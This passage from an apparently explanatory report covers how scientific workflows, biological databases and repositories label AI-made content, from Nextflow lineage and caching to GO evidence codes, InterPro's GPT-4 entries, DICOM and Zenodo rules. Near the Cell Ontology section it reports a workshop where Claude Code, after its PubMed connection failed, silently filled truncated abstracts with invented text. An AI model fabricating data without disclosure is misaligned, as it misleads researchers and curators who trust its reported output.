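Lineage can preserve some of these attempts. If the kidney agent had clustered the cells in six ways, each as a complete Nextflow run, the lineage store would hold six run records with their parameters. A reviewer could then see that there had been alternatives, but the laboratory would need the agent's transcript to find out why the agent preferred one of them.

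### When an AI agent chooses the steps

Some workflow managers could already change the planned steps during a run. Snakemake does this with checkpoints, after which it recalculates the remaining steps from the latest output. A kidney workflow might use a checkpoint to let a model decide whether to split a cluster in two. The log would show that the splitting step ran, but not why. Alnasir's decision provenance is meant to record that reason.

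Nextflow 26.10 can run an AI agent as part of a workflow. Seqera's *Agents* describes this preview feature. The workflow's author declares the agent much like any other task, with inputs, an output, a prompt and a list of permitted tools, which can include other steps of the workflow. If the kidney agent chose between two clustering methods offered as tools, Nextflow would run the chosen method as a separate task and record it with its inputs in the lineage.

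This record is less complete if the author also gives the agent a shell. The agent can then run any command its container allows, and Seqera's example lineage record has no field for those commands. A separate, optional trace logs the agent's execution in readable form. A laboratory that permits shell access should turn on the trace and archive it with the results, since the lineage record alone could omit most of the analysis.

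An AI agent can also operate a workflow manager from outside, as a person would. Sherman and colleagues describe agents that search Nextflow's library of ready-made modules, read the instructions and run the modules through shell commands. Seqera's *Migrating to 26.04* describes a new, terse log format that lets an AI agent follow a run while reading less text. Galaxy also appears to have an interface for AI software, since the Galaxy Project's release notes list fixes to its Model Context Protocol component. Each run may then have a good log, while the reason for starting the next run is recorded only in the agent's conversation. If the agent uses a researcher's account, the log may also name the researcher as the person who launched every run.

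Few people seem to use the built-in Nextflow agents. By November 2026, Nextflow's *nf-agent-pi* (2026), the plugin that runs agents in containers, had 623 downloads, and *nf-agent* (2026), a lighter alternative, had 24. Both had been available since August. Downloads can include automated tests, so the number of users may be lower.

### When a model supplies a value inside a task

Suppose the kidney laboratory writes an ordinary Nextflow task to name its clusters. The task's script sends a gene list to a remote language model, under a name that always points to the provider's latest version, and saves the reply. The cache would then work as follows:

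1. In March, Nextflow computes a hash from the script, the gene list for cluster 17, the container and the other listed items. It finds no match, so it runs the script. The model replies "regulatory T cells", and Nextflow stores the answer.
2. In May, the provider replaces the model behind that name.
3. In June, the laboratory resumes the run to add a figure. The script, gene list and container are the same, so the hash is too.
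4. Nextflow finds the stored answer and reuses it without contacting the model.

The matching hash shows that the laboratory would send the same request. It contains no information about the provider's side, so it can't show that the model would return the same answer. Even without the change in May, repeated runs of one prompt can give different answers. If somebody deletes the working folder and resumes the run, Nextflow has to execute the task again, and the model might now answer "activated T cells" although the hashed task description hasn't changed.

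The cache can also hide a change the laboratory made on purpose. A script might read the model's name from an environment variable, which is set outside the script. Nextflow's list of what goes into the hash doesn't include environment variables, so a researcher could switch to a better model, resume the run and get the old model's answer without warning.

This weakness is older than language models. Snakemake's *Between workflow caching* describes a cache that several workflows can share, using the example of a task that downloads a list of world cities. The hash covers the download command but not what the server sends back, so the cache would keep the old list after the website had updated it. A downloaded file is still easier to check than a language model's answer, because the file's publisher can provide a version number and a checksum, while the answer has no official copy to compare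 it with.

Nextflow's agent feature fixes part of the problem. Its hash includes the model's name, the provider's address, the prompt, the inputs and the tools, so a change to any of these triggers a new call. Seqera warns that resuming an agent "only replays a stored run" because language models are non-deterministic. The hash also stays the same if the provider changes the model without renaming it.

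The lineage record for an agent includes a field called `resolvedModel`, presumably for the exact model version used, but the field is empty in Seqera's example. According to the documentation for Nextflow's lighter plugin, the prefix in a name such as "openai/gpt-5-mini" refers to the format of the request, so the request may have gone through a service run by a company other than OpenAI. The run's saved configuration might give the service's address, unless somebody set it through an environment variable.

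Six additions would repair the record. The last column compares them with Seqera's example of an agent's lineage record:

| Field | What to save for cluster 17 | In Nextflow's example record |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version that the provider reports, with the date | The requested name; the field for the resolved model is empty |
| Prompt | The full text sent, including standing instructions and the gene list | The instructions, a prompt template and the inputs |
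| Settings | Temperature, any random seed and any limits on the answer | A limit on the number of tool-calling rounds, but no temperature or seed |
| Raw response | The whole reply, before a script extracts the cell name | The final result, in a linked record; the optional trace may hold more |
| Tool versions | The version of each program the model used, and its container | A list of tools and a container field, both empty in the example |
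| Human edits | The name before and after the edit, who changed it, when and on what evidence | No field |

The raw response matters because a script may discard useful information. If the model had replied "regulatory T cells, or possibly activated T cells", a script that kept only the first name would have lost the second possibility. The workflow manager also cannot record corrections that the curator makes in a spreadsheet after the workflow finishes. If the curator instead saved them in a separate file, and a final task applied them to the table, the log would include that file as an input.

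Ellerm and colleagues studied workflows that run across several institutions. In their solution, each remote computer records its own step, including its hardware, while the step runs, and software then joins the records. A model provider is in a similar position to one of those remote computers, but even a careful laboratory can save only the details that the provider chooses to send back.

Caching is still reasonable because the stored answer is the one that went into the published table, and anyone who re-executes the analysis should use it. Nextflow lets authors turn the cache off for an agent, but the agent would then produce a new answer each time, which might change the table. It makes more sense to archive the original reply and call the model again separately to test whether cluster 17 gets the same name.

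### Declaring AI-written code

Workflow logs don't show who wrote the code, so researchers have proposed ways to record this in the code repository. An April 2026 blog post from the Netherlands eScience Center describes a declaration file, `aidecl.yaml`, that applies to a whole project. Besides the models and the level of use, the file can list which modules had AI help, what security reviews took place and how much computing the models needed. Adding one takes about five minutes, according to the post.

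A companion program checks the file for contradictions, such as a declaration that the project used no AI alongside a list of three models. It can't verify that a consistent declaration is true. The format is deliberately simple, and the post contrasts it with formal software inventories such as SPDX and CycloneDX, which legal teams and security auditors use to track every component but can be too complex for a single researcher.

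The kidney laboratory's file could state that an AI agent wrote the clustering module and that a person reviewed it. It wouldn't identify the line that set the number of clusters. Labels inside the source code can be more precise. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *A Proposal for Voluntary AI Disclosure in OCaml Code*, suggests them for OCaml, a programming language that allows authors to attach machine-readable attributes to their code. An attribute can cover a package, a file or a single definition, and a more specific label overrides a broader one. The proposal has four values:

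| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `none` | No AI involvement |
| `ai-assisted` | A person wrote the code and AI edited or refined it |
| `ai-generated` | AI wrote the code, with a person prompting and reviewing |
| `autonomous` | AI wrote the code without human oversight |

Code with no label counts as "unknown" rather than human-written, so old or careless projects are not assumed to be free of AI. Authors can also name the model and its provider, and repeat those fields if several models contributed.

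Madhavapeddy intends the label to reflect the current state of the code. After reviewing and editing a generated file, he changes its label to `ai-assisted`, and after a substantial rewrite he removes the label. This helps a reader who wants to know whether a person takes responsibility for the code, but it makes the label a poor record of origin. If researchers later found that a particular model tended to write faulty clustering code, a search for that model's name would miss every file that no longer had a label. Earlier labels might survive in the project's version history, but only if somebody had saved them there.

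A third option is to label commits, the sets of changes saved in the version control system Git. A commit message can name an AI tool as a co-author, and some coding agents add such a line automatically. This keeps the label with the exact change and its date. Some projects have begun to set rules for these labels. Seqera's *Nextflow 26.08.0-edge* lists, among the release's changes, a note about AI co-authorship in the instruction file that Nextflow's developers keep for the coding agent Claude.

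Madhavapeddy decided against commit labels for two reasons. First, whoever commits code may not have written it, since a researcher can commit an AI agent's work and an agent can commit code that a person has largely rewritten. Second, developers often tidy a project's history by "squashing" several commits into one or "rebasing" a series of commits, which rewrites them on top of newer code. Either can destroy the link between a change and its author, whereas a label in the source file survives. For the kidney pipeline, it would be sensible to keep both a source label for readers and an unedited commit history for anyone who has to investigate an error.

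Neither proposal includes figures on how much scientific software carries a declaration. Both were just starting in April 2026, when the Netherlands eScience Center was asking for early adopters and Madhavapeddy was beginning with his own libraries. He had also noticed that the people he talked to were reluctant to declare AI use because they expected others to judge them for it. If that reluctance is widespread, voluntary declarations will undercount AI-written code, and the undeclared cases won't be a random sample.

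## How biological databases label machine-made annotations

Authors choose whether to declare AI-written code. Labeling is less optional in the main molecular biology databases, which record some kind of evidence with almost every annotation. Computers produce most of these annotations, and the databases had labels for them long before language models could write any.

### One inference, two codes

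The Gene Ontology (GO) is a structured vocabulary for describing what genes do, whose terms have definitions and fixed relations to one another. A GO annotation links a gene's product, usually a protein, to one term and includes a code for the evidence. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1.1 million annotations based directly on experiments. Nobody has done experiments on most genes in most species, so GO also accepts several kinds of inference.

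One kind of annotation is inferred from evolutionary relationships. Suppose experiments show that a protein repairs DNA in yeast and that a related protein does the same in mice. Both probably inherited the function from a common ancestor, in which case their relatives in other species probably have it too. The Gene Ontology (GO) has two codes for annotations inferred this way, depending on how much of the reasoning an expert reviewed.

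The Gene Ontology (GO) evidence code IBA stands for "inferred from biological aspect of ancestor". An expert studies the family tree of a group of proteins and marks the branches where a function appeared or disappeared. Descendant proteins then receive annotations based on these marks. The trees cover 144 organisms, and by July 2025 experts had worked on 11,036 protein families. According to the GO Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes*, users can trace each of these inferences back to the experiments behind it.

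The second code is IEA, "inferred from electronic annotation". A newly sequenced fish, for example, isn't among the 144 organisms, so its proteins aren't on the trees. A program called TreeGrafter finds where each protein would fit on a tree and copies the functions from that point. The expert marked this same tree, but no expert has checked where the program put the protein.

Researchers can identify TreeGrafter's annotations by their reference field, but not by the IEA code alone, because other automatic pipelines also use it. The reference is GO_REF:0000118 in QuickGO, a website for browsing annotations, and PMID:30032202 in files from RefSeq, a collection of reference sequences at the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. Removing every IEA annotation removes TreeGrafter's too, and a researcher who wants to keep them has to search for both references.

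For an IBA annotation, an expert reviewed a model of the whole protein family, not necessarily each protein in it. A single decision about a branch of the family can lead to annotations for proteins in dozens of species. If that decision is wrong, so are all the annotations that follow from it.

The share of annotations that people have reviewed can be small. Aleksander and colleagues report about 108,000 annotations for RNA molecules that don't code for proteins. Some 13,000 of these come from experiments that a curator read about, and 5,000 come from other evidence that a person reviewed. Computers inferred the other 90,000.

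### Evidence and assertion

GO's codes combine two pieces of information: what supports an annotation, and whether a person or a computer made the statement. The second is the assertion method. Nadendla, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *ECO*, describe a larger vocabulary that separates them, the Evidence and Conclusion Ontology (ECO). Its branch for assertion methods has only two terms, "manual assertion" and "automatic assertion". Every type of evidence comes in both a manual and an automatic version, as these two examples show:

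| Evidence | Manual assertion | Automatic assertion |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory test of an enzyme | A curator reads the paper and records the function | A language model reads the paper and records the function |
| Similarity to a known protein | A curator compares the sequences and decides that they share a function | A program finds the similarity and copies the function |

The combination in the top right cell used to be mostly theoretical. Nadendla and colleagues created automatic versions of all their evidence terms for consistency, although nobody had yet used some types of evidence in automatic curation. Language models that can read papers now make such combinations practical.

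ECO has no assertion method for a machine draft that a person approved. If a language model finds an enzyme's function in a paper and a curator clicks "accept", the evidence is still the laboratory test and the assertion is now manual. A curator who had read the paper without help would have used the same term. When the machine supplies the evidence instead, as when a curator accepts a computer's prediction, the term can be "computational inference used in manual assertion", which records both contributions.

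By October 2025, ECO had grown to more than 2,000 active terms, according to OBO Foundry, a group that coordinates open biological ontologies. ECO's team recently added terms for machine learning methods, which it developed with UniProt, the European Bioinformatics Institute and the Alliance of Genome Resources. These terms let a database record that an annotation came from machine learning rather than, say, a sequence comparison. They identify the type of method but not the particular model or its version.

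Some of this detail can be lost when data move. GO's standard annotation file uses GO's own codes, so databases that use ECO have to convert ECO's specific terms to these broader codes. The conversion used to follow ECO's hierarchy automatically, but Nadendla and colleagues found that it sometimes produced the wrong GO code. They now assign a GO code to each term individually. That fixes the errors, but an automatic annotation with a machine learning term would presumably still get IEA, the same code as TreeGrafter's annotations.

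### Reviewed and unreviewed proteins

UniProt is the standard public collection of protein sequences and functions, and its main database has two parts. Expert curators review the entries in Swiss-Prot, while automated systems annotate those in TrEMBL without review. The January 2026 release (2026_01) contained 574,627 Swiss-Prot entries and 202,556,314 TrEMBL entries, so people had reviewed fewer than 0.3% of the total (UniProt, 2026).

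The total had been about 246 million in release 2024_04, according to Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*. It fell because UniProt changed which entries it keeps, not because curators had reviewed more of them. UniProt's *Upcoming changes in our selection of Reference Proteomes* (2025) describes a plan to limit unreviewed entries mainly to reference proteomes, which are representative sets of proteins for a species. Exceptions include proteins with experimental GO annotations or a known 3D structure. The other sequences remain in a separate archive. Someone who copied an annotation in 2024 and kept only the protein's identifier may now find the sequence there, but would need an old release to see the evidence for the annotation.

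"Reviewed" is a rough guide to a whole entry. Swiss-Prot includes computer predictions that a curator has evaluated, and curators use rules to help them write entries. One set of 1,421 such rules appears in *The PROSITE database for protein families, domains, and sites*. UniProt therefore also attaches evidence to individual statements. As *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* (2026) explains, users can follow this evidence back to a paper, a rule or an algorithm. In the raw data, the evidence tag for one enzyme's reaction reads:

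```
{ECO:0000269|PubMed:36048923}
```

The first part is ECO's term for experimental evidence used in a manual assertion, and the second identifies the paper. This example comes from *bioreason pro v2*, a dataset on Hugging Face that includes a copy of UniProt data. Copying the data preserved the tag because the tag is part of the same text as the statement it supports.

### Rules, learned rules and a language model

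Three systems supply much of the automatic annotation in TrEMBL:

| System | Where its annotations come from | What a reader can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| UniRule | Curators write rules that copy experimentally supported information to similar proteins | The rule |
| ARBA | Software finds patterns in existing annotations and turns them into rules | The rule, in readable form |
| ProtNLM | A language model reads a protein's amino acid sequence and writes a name | A score and alternative names, in a separate tool |

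A UniRule rule might label every bacterial protein in a certain family as catalysing a certain reaction. ARBA, the Association-Rule-Based Annotator, uses machine learning to produce similar rules. According to the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a UniProt partner, unsuitable data is excluded first. When UniProt gave ARBA a new set of protein family patterns, ARBA generated 9,141 rules and almost 120 million predictions, or about 13,000 per rule. One bad rule could therefore mislabel thousands of proteins, although users could find them all by searching for the rule.

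ProtNLM, a model from Google Research, has no rules that a reader can look up. Its developers trained it on about 30 million protein sequences and then on sequences with labels. UniProt uses it to name proteins that it previously listed as "uncharacterized". There were initially about 49 million of these names, according to MaizeGDB, a maize gene database that copied some of them. By release 2024_04 there were 28 million, according to Bateman and colleagues. Deleted entries or names from other systems could explain the drop, and the cuts of January 2026 have probably changed the number again.

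When ProtNLM's names were new, UniProt (2022) warned that machine learning can produce plausible but incorrect predictions. It offered an online notebook that showed one model's score for a name, along with the ten most likely names. Protein pages at the time didn't include the score, so readers couldn't tell from the page whether a name had scored far above the alternatives or only slightly above them.

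### Predictions that the Gene Ontology leaves out

GO is stricter than UniProt about including predictions. It works with the organisers of CAFA, a competition to predict protein functions, where many recent entrants used deep learning, which ProtNLM also uses. GO doesn't include the entrants' predictions because, according to Aleksander and colleagues, they aren't yet precise enough and GO aims to be a reliable source of reviewed knowledge.

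GO does accept machine-made annotations, including TreeGrafter's. But TreeGrafter uses trees that experts have reviewed, and experts also check many of the rules in GO's other pipelines. A deep learning model has no comparable trees or rules for experts to review in advance, so its measured precision matters more.

GO could have included the predictions under their own reference and let users filter them out. This would have provided annotations for many proteins that otherwise have none, but anyone who forgot to filter would have got the predictions too. Developers also use GO to train and check AI models, and it would be a worse check if it contained predictions from similar models. On balance, GO's caution seems reasonable, particularly as researchers who want these predictions can get them elsewhere.

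### InterPro's GPT-4 entries

InterPro, which groups proteins into families, has gone further than most databases in labelling text from a language model. It combines signatures from a dozen other databases. Each signature is a computer model that recognises members of a family. Curators normally write a name, a short name and a description for each new entry, which is slow for signatures from PANTHER, a large database that supplies no descriptions.

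Blum, Andreeva and colleagues (2024), in *InterPro*, describe how they used OpenAI's GPT-4 for the task:

1. For each family, software collected the names and functions of any matching proteins in Swiss-Prot.
2. GPT-4 received this information and wrote a summary of the family's function. Its instructions also allowed it to use its own knowledge.
3. Curators checked a subset of the summaries and rated most of them highly. InterPro then released 5,491 descriptions in release 97.
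4. The team added names and short names to the task, which allowed software to create complete entries.

Between releases 99 and 101, InterPro created 3,887 entries this way: 3,316 for PANTHER families, 507 for NCBIFAM families and 64 for CATH-Gene3D groups. Release 101, from July 2024, had 45,899 entries, so about one in twelve had started with GPT-4.

The InterPro website puts an "AI" label beside an entry's AI-generated name, short name and description, and marks the entry as unreviewed. A warning notice links to documentation of the method, including the model's name and an example of the input. Readers can report mistakes through a feedback button.

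Curators can later review and approve the text, and the next release shows the new status. In an example from Blum and colleagues, a curator revised the description of entry IPR053140 and added a scientific paper as evidence. The entry kept its "AI" label, so readers could see that the text was originally machine-generated and that a person had since worked on it. This is better than Madhavapeddy's proposal for OCaml code, in which a substantial rewrite removes the label and, with it, the record of the code's origin.

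The documentation gives less detail on how GPT-4 produced a particular description. It includes one sample input, not the input for each family. GPT-4 could also draw on its training data, so a sentence might come from there or from a curated Swiss-Prot entry. A curator who wants to check the sentence has to find the evidence again.

InterPro may also need to distinguish between models in future. Blum and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate GPT-4, and curators preferred its descriptions to GPT-4's in 45.5% of direct comparisons. InterPro hasn't used the smaller model on its website. The team promises always to indicate which model wrote an annotation, but if it does this on a single documentation page, it would have to keep the page's old versions so that readers could identify the model behind older entries.

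### Whether the label travels

UniProt's rules, which annotate millions of proteins, are based on InterPro's families but mostly don't need GPT-4's text about them. The rules depend on whether a protein matches a family's signature, which comes from PANTHER or another database. The information that a UniRule rule then adds comes from reviewed proteins. A curator might still read GPT-4's description while writing a rule and repeat a mistake from it. The tag on the resulting annotation would then lead to the rule, with nothing to show that GPT-4 was the source.

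The names and descriptions can spread more directly. The program InterProScan compares new sequences with InterPro's signatures and links the matches to InterPro entries. According to *InterProScan 6* (2026), its users include UniProt, Ensembl (a genome database) and MGnify Genomes (a collection of microbial genomes). Other researchers download InterPro's data in bulk. Blum and colleagues describe the "AI" label only as a feature of the website and don't say whether the download files have an equivalent field. Anyone who relies on those files should check for one before treating the names as curators' work.

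If a table includes the entry's identifier, IPR053140, readers can look up the entry and see its label and review status. If it gives only the family's name, they first have to work out where the name came from.

Another approach is to make the label part of the data's name. Paysan-Lafosse, Andreeva and colleagues (2024), in *The Pfam protein families database*, describe deep learning predictions of protein family membership that increased Pfam's coverage of UniProt by 8.8%. Pfam keeps these predictions separate from its ordinary matches under the name Pfam-N, which appears on the website, in the programming interface and in the download files. MaizeGDB similarly put "ProtNLM" in the names of files it made from UniProt's data. A label in a file name is easier to lose, because it isn't copied when a user copies a row into another table.

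### AI agents that edit the vocabulary

AI agents now help write ontologies. A mistake in an ontology can spread further than a wrong annotation, because everyone who uses a term relies on its definition. The kidney laboratory, for example, would probably take the term "regulatory T cell" from the Cell Ontology, a vocabulary of cell types. CELLxGENE, a large public collection of single-cell data, requires Cell Ontology terms in every dataset.

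In *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues, 2025), a new term goes through these steps:

1. An editor or outside contributor opens a ticket that proposes the term, and an editor decides whether it is suitable.
2. If necessary, a language model searches the literature and drafts a definition with references, which an editor checks and revises.
3. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding agent, edits the ontology's files and submits the changes as a pull request, a proposal that others can examine before accepting it.
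4. Software checks for technical errors.
5. A curator reviews the changes, asks the agent for corrections if needed, and merges them into the ontology.

Editors had merged 73 of Copilot's pull requests by the time the paper was revised. The revised version describes the December 2025 release, which had 3,228 terms. We can't calculate the proportion of terms that Copilot edited from these two figures, because a pull request can contain several changes or just a very small one.

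The pull request records the exact changes, the agent that made them and the person who accepted them. However, it stays on GitHub, while most users download the finished ontology. Tan and colleagues describe how contributors receive credit in the ontology through ORCID, a system of identifiers for researchers, but mention no equivalent field for an AI agent. A user who wanted to know whether a language model had drafted a definition would have to search the project's history.

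The GO team also uses an agent to research and create terms. Aleksander and colleagues say it combines a language model with software that checks the ontology for errors, and that they are still evaluating it. The agent is called dragon-ai-agent and runs Anthropic's Claude Code through GitHub (Carbon, Moxon and colleagues, *Agents for Everyone*, 2026).

Carbon and colleagues also report a failure that no label would have explained. In April 2026, 37 participants in their workshop practised curation with Claude Code. One exercise was to add the abstracts of published papers to a table. The agent's connection to PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, sometimes failed. When it did, the agent switched to a source that cut the abstracts short, then filled in the missing text from its training data without telling anyone.

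Many participants noticed that the abstracts weren't real. The organisers worked out why by reading the agents' traces afterwards, which showed whether an abstract had been copied or invented. An "AI-generated" label on the table would have been accurate, but it would also have applied to the runs that worked. Carbon and colleagues recommend that software also check an agent's output against the original source before the agent finishes.

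### Versions, statements and approvals

A label is more useful for tracing errors if it identifies the version of the model, applies to a single statement and shows whether a person approved a machine's draft. The main labels differ on all three:

| Label | Model or method | Smallest unit | Approved machine draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO evidence code and reference | Names the pipeline | One annotation | No separate code |
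| UniProt evidence tag | Names the paper, rule or algorithm | One statement | No separate code |
| InterPro "AI" label | Linked documentation names the model | One name or description | Review status shows it |
| Cell Ontology pull request | Names the agent | One set of changes | The merge shows it, on GitHub |

The most common weakness of these labels is that they don't distinguish between versions of a model. Pfam-N came from one kind of neural network in 2022 and from a different one in July 2024, but the name stayed the same. ProtNLM also kept its name when it grew from a single model to several. If researchers found a fault in the first Pfam-N model, they couldn't use the name alone to find the affected predictions.

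The database's release number can fill this gap if users record it. Aleksander and colleagues ask anyone who publishes an analysis with GO to cite the release, and they keep old releases in a public archive. Citing the release would also help with ARBA, which regenerates its rules for each UniProt release.

These databases already label single statements well, and the kidney table lacked such labels. Machine-written drafts that a person has approved are harder to label, and they are likely to become more common. Bateman and colleagues were testing language models that summarise papers for UniProt's curators, and were considering sending drafts to the papers' authors for review. Under ECO's two assertion methods, a draft that an author skimmed and accepted could look the same as a curator's own work. A third method, for approved machine drafts, would distinguish the two.

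A label can also meet all the formal requirements and still give very little information. SIBiLS, a literature service from the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, searches papers for terms from 32 vocabularies and has produced about 16 billion annotations. Caucheteur, Flament and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enhancing the SIB Literature Services (SIBiLS) with annotations to support biocuration* that SIBiLS gives all its own annotations the same ECO code and a confidence score of 0.5 by default. Annotations from manual curation elsewhere can receive a score of 1.0. The score therefore repeats the distinction between automatic and manual work that the ECO code already records.

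A check of 50 abstracts found that about 90% of the annotations were correct, so SIBiLS's default score of 0.5 isn't the probability that an annotation is correct. In one paper on thyroid surgery, SIBiLS linked the word "thyroid" correctly to the gland and wrongly to a drug made from thyroid extract. With the default settings, both links have the same code and score. Caucheteur and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely between vocabularies, so replacing the 0.5 with the measured accuracy of each vocabulary would give users a useful way to filter annotations.

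## Labels in other sciences and general repositories, and how often depositors use them

Outside molecular biology, depositors often label their own data, so labeling depends on which fields the standard offers and whether depositors use them. Standards for wildlife photographs and medical images have fields for labeling individual records, while general repositories rely mostly on a written description.

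### Camera-trap photographs

A camera trap takes pictures at set times or whenever an animal moves in front of it. Camtrap DP is a format for sharing the pictures together with the species names and counts that people or software derive from them. The biodiversity standards organisation TDWG maintains it. The format's list of fields, TDWG's *Data*, includes four about classification:

| Field | What it holds | Example |
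|---|---|---|
| `classificationMethod` | "human" or "machine" | machine |
| `classifiedBy` | The name of the person or algorithm | MegaDetector V5 |
| `classificationTimestamp` | The date and time | 2020-08-22T10:25:19Z |
| `classificationProbability` | The degree of certainty, from 0 to 1 | 0.95 |

Each observation has its own values for the four fields, so one dataset can mix human and machine work and still distinguish them. The algorithm's name can also include its version, which most labels in the biological databases lack. But all four fields are optional, and a blank field doesn't mean a person did the work.

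The fields also hold only the most recent classification, which causes trouble when a person checks a machine's answer. Suppose a project handles one photograph like this:

1. In May, a model classifies the animal as a wolf with a probability of 0.62. The record shows "machine" and the model's name.
2. In June, a volunteer looks at the photograph, agrees and saves the record. It now shows "human" and the volunteer's name.
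3. In July, researchers discover that the model mistakes large dogs for wolves. They search for its name to find the records that need rechecking, and this one doesn't appear.

A project can avoid this loss because Camtrap DP allows several classifications of one photograph, so the model's classification can stay in one row while the volunteer's goes in another. Observations of whole events, such as a series of photographs of one passing animal, shouldn't overlap like this, because ecologists add up their counts. A project could therefore keep both classifications for each photograph and publish only the final one for the event.

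Another limit is that the four fields describe a whole observation, which may include the species, the number of animals, their sex and their behaviour. If a model named the species and a person added the behaviour, the fields can record only the model or the person, not both.

### What "MachineObservation" means

Darwin Core is a broader TDWG standard for records of organisms, from museum specimens to sightings. One of its fields, `basisOfRecord`, can contain the value "MachineObservation", which sounds like a label for AI identifications but isn't one. TDWG's *Darwin Core Quick Reference Guide* (2023) defines it as the output of a machine observation process and lists photographs, videos, audio recordings and telemetry as examples. The value describes how somebody captured the evidence, and has nothing to do with who or what identified the species:

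| Record | `basisOfRecord` |
|---|---|
| An expert identifies a wolf in a camera-trap photograph | MachineObservation |
| A model identifies a wolf in a camera-trap photograph | MachineObservation |
| A ranger sees a wolf and writes it in a notebook | HumanObservation |
| A model identifies a pressed plant in a museum from a scan | PreservedSpecimen |

GBIF, the largest aggregator of such records, uses the term in the same sense in its guide to camera traps, which groups the traps with satellites, drones and acoustic sensors. A researcher who removed every "MachineObservation" to avoid AI identifications would therefore lose the wolf that an expert identified and keep the plant that a model identified.

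Darwin Core's `identifiedBy` field records who made an identification, but its definition covers only people, groups and organisations. Another field records how far somebody has verified the identification. A publisher can name a model in the remarks or in `dynamicProperties`, a field for extra information under headings the publisher chooses. Converting a Camtrap DP dataset to Darwin Core can therefore turn a value that software can filter into a sentence that a person has to read.

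Some users have noticed these gaps. In *Expressing Evidence and Confidence for Image-Based Organism Identification*, a post on GBIF's forum, a user describes a colleague who identifies seabed animals in video from an underwater vehicle. The video may show only the top of a starfish, although telling the species apart can require seeing the underside. The colleague sometimes relies on knowing that only one pink species lives in the region. The user could find no standard Darwin Core term for such evidence or for the resulting confidence, and named Camtrap DP's probability field as the nearest equivalent.

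iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify photographs of wildlife, has software that suggests species. A thread on its forum, *Include computer vision model version in identification metadata*, proposes recording which version of the model made a suggestion. One participant, who corrects other people's identifications in bulk, blames careless use of the suggestions for widespread errors in Gomphaceae, a family of fungi. That is one person's impression and not a count. But a version number would make it possible to produce a count, and to find the identifications that came from an older model.

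### Medical images and protein structures

DICOM, the standard format for medical images, has separate fields for a machine's interpretations of real data and for data that a machine made up.

DICOM has a Synthetic Data flag for artificial data, with the values "YES" and "NO". *Add Synthetic Data Flag* (2024) explains that synthetic images are useful for training models and testing systems but can be impossible to tell from a patient's scan. Their other metadata may also be misleading, because a synthetic image can name the real scanner model and X-ray voltage that the software was imitating.

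Under DICOM, content derived from synthetic data should also have the flag set to "YES". None of the labels in the biological databases has an equivalent rule. Whether the rule works depends on the software, because the flag is optional and a program that ignores it will drop it. DICOM also states that the flag isn't meant to stop people who deliberately insert false images into medical records, since they would leave it out.

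DICOM's label for interpretation applies to segmentation, which means outlining an organ or tumour on a scan. DICOM (2024) requires every outlined segment to be marked "AUTOMATIC", "SEMIAUTOMATIC" or "MANUAL", so one file can hold a kidney that a radiologist drew by hand and a tumour that software found. The current edition, DICOM (2026), also requires the algorithm's name unless the segment is manual. A fuller description of the algorithm is optional.

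"SEMIAUTOMATIC" means a segment calculated with user assistance, such as when a radiologist clicks on a tumour to guide the software. The correct value is less clear when the software draws the outline alone and the radiologist approves it unchanged. "AUTOMATIC" is also broad, covering both a simple brightness threshold and a neural network. Still, this label is stronger than Camtrap DP's because the standard doesn't allow it to be left blank.

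Structural biologists mainly separate machine predictions from experimental structures by keeping them in different databases. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) holds structures based on experiments and stopped accepting purely computed models in 2006. Predictions from the AI system AlphaFold are in a separate database. The PDB's US website now displays these predictions beside experimental structures, with a different icon and style of identifier.

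The separation is weaker once somebody downloads the files. AlphaFold's files store a confidence score for each part of a protein in the column that experimental files use for the B-factor, a measure of how much an atom's position varies. A higher number means greater confidence when the file comes from AlphaFold, but usually greater uncertainty when it comes from an experiment. A program that doesn't check a file's source could therefore treat the most reliable parts of a prediction as the least reliable.

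### Zenodo's rules

Many datasets have no specialist database and end up in a general repository. Zenodo, which CERN runs, accepts research output from every field. Its rules on AI are in *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?*, and apply to text, code, images and data alike:

- **Research basis.** Research by the listed authors must underlie the deposit. They may use AI as a tool, "but not as the source of the research itself".
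- **Responsibility.** The depositor and the listed creators answer for everything in the record, including errors and invented references that came from an AI tool.
- **Creators.** Nobody may list an AI tool as a creator or contributor, because it can't consent to publication or be accountable for the work.
- **Disclosure.** Zenodo expects depositors to disclose substantive AI use in the record's description. They might state which tools they used, for what purpose, and which parts of the work were affected.
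- **Fabrication.** Depositors may not present AI-generated results as real observations, experiments or analyses. Synthetic data are acceptable if the record describes them clearly and documents the method.
- **Removal.** Failing to disclose AI use is not by itself a reason for Zenodo to remove a record.

The kidney laboratory could comply by writing that an AI agent named twenty clusters and a curator approved twelve of the names. That would be true and useful, but unless the laboratory also listed the eight clusters whose names weren't approved, the transplant group wouldn't know that cluster 17 was one of them.

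It is harder to decide whether the table belongs on Zenodo at all. Zenodo's policy permits AI help with data analysis but rules out raw AI output uploaded as a primary research artefact. The eight unchecked names are raw AI output, but the rest of the table comes from real tissue and sequencing. They would probably be allowed, since Zenodo mainly considers whether human research underlies the work. A deposit in which an agent chose the question, ran the analysis and wrote the conclusions would be more doubtful.

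This gives depositors an incentive not to disclose AI use. A depositor who admits that an agent did nearly everything may draw attention to a breach of the rule on research basis, whereas one who says nothing breaks no rule that leads to removal by itself. Zenodo does have reasons to be lenient. According to *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?*, the repository doesn't assess the scientific correctness of submissions, so it would struggle to determine who made what. Removing every undisclosed case could also destroy sound data just because a disclosure was missing. As a compromise, Zenodo could leave such records online and add a visible notice once somebody establishes that a depositor omitted AI use.

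Zenodo's *AI Usage Notice v1.0*, last revised in July 2026, describes planned optional features that would use AI to suggest keywords, titles and descriptions to depositors. The interface would put a prominent label and an icon beside each suggestion. The notice doesn't say whether the label would stay on the published record after the depositor accepted the suggestion.

### Free text and fields that software can filter

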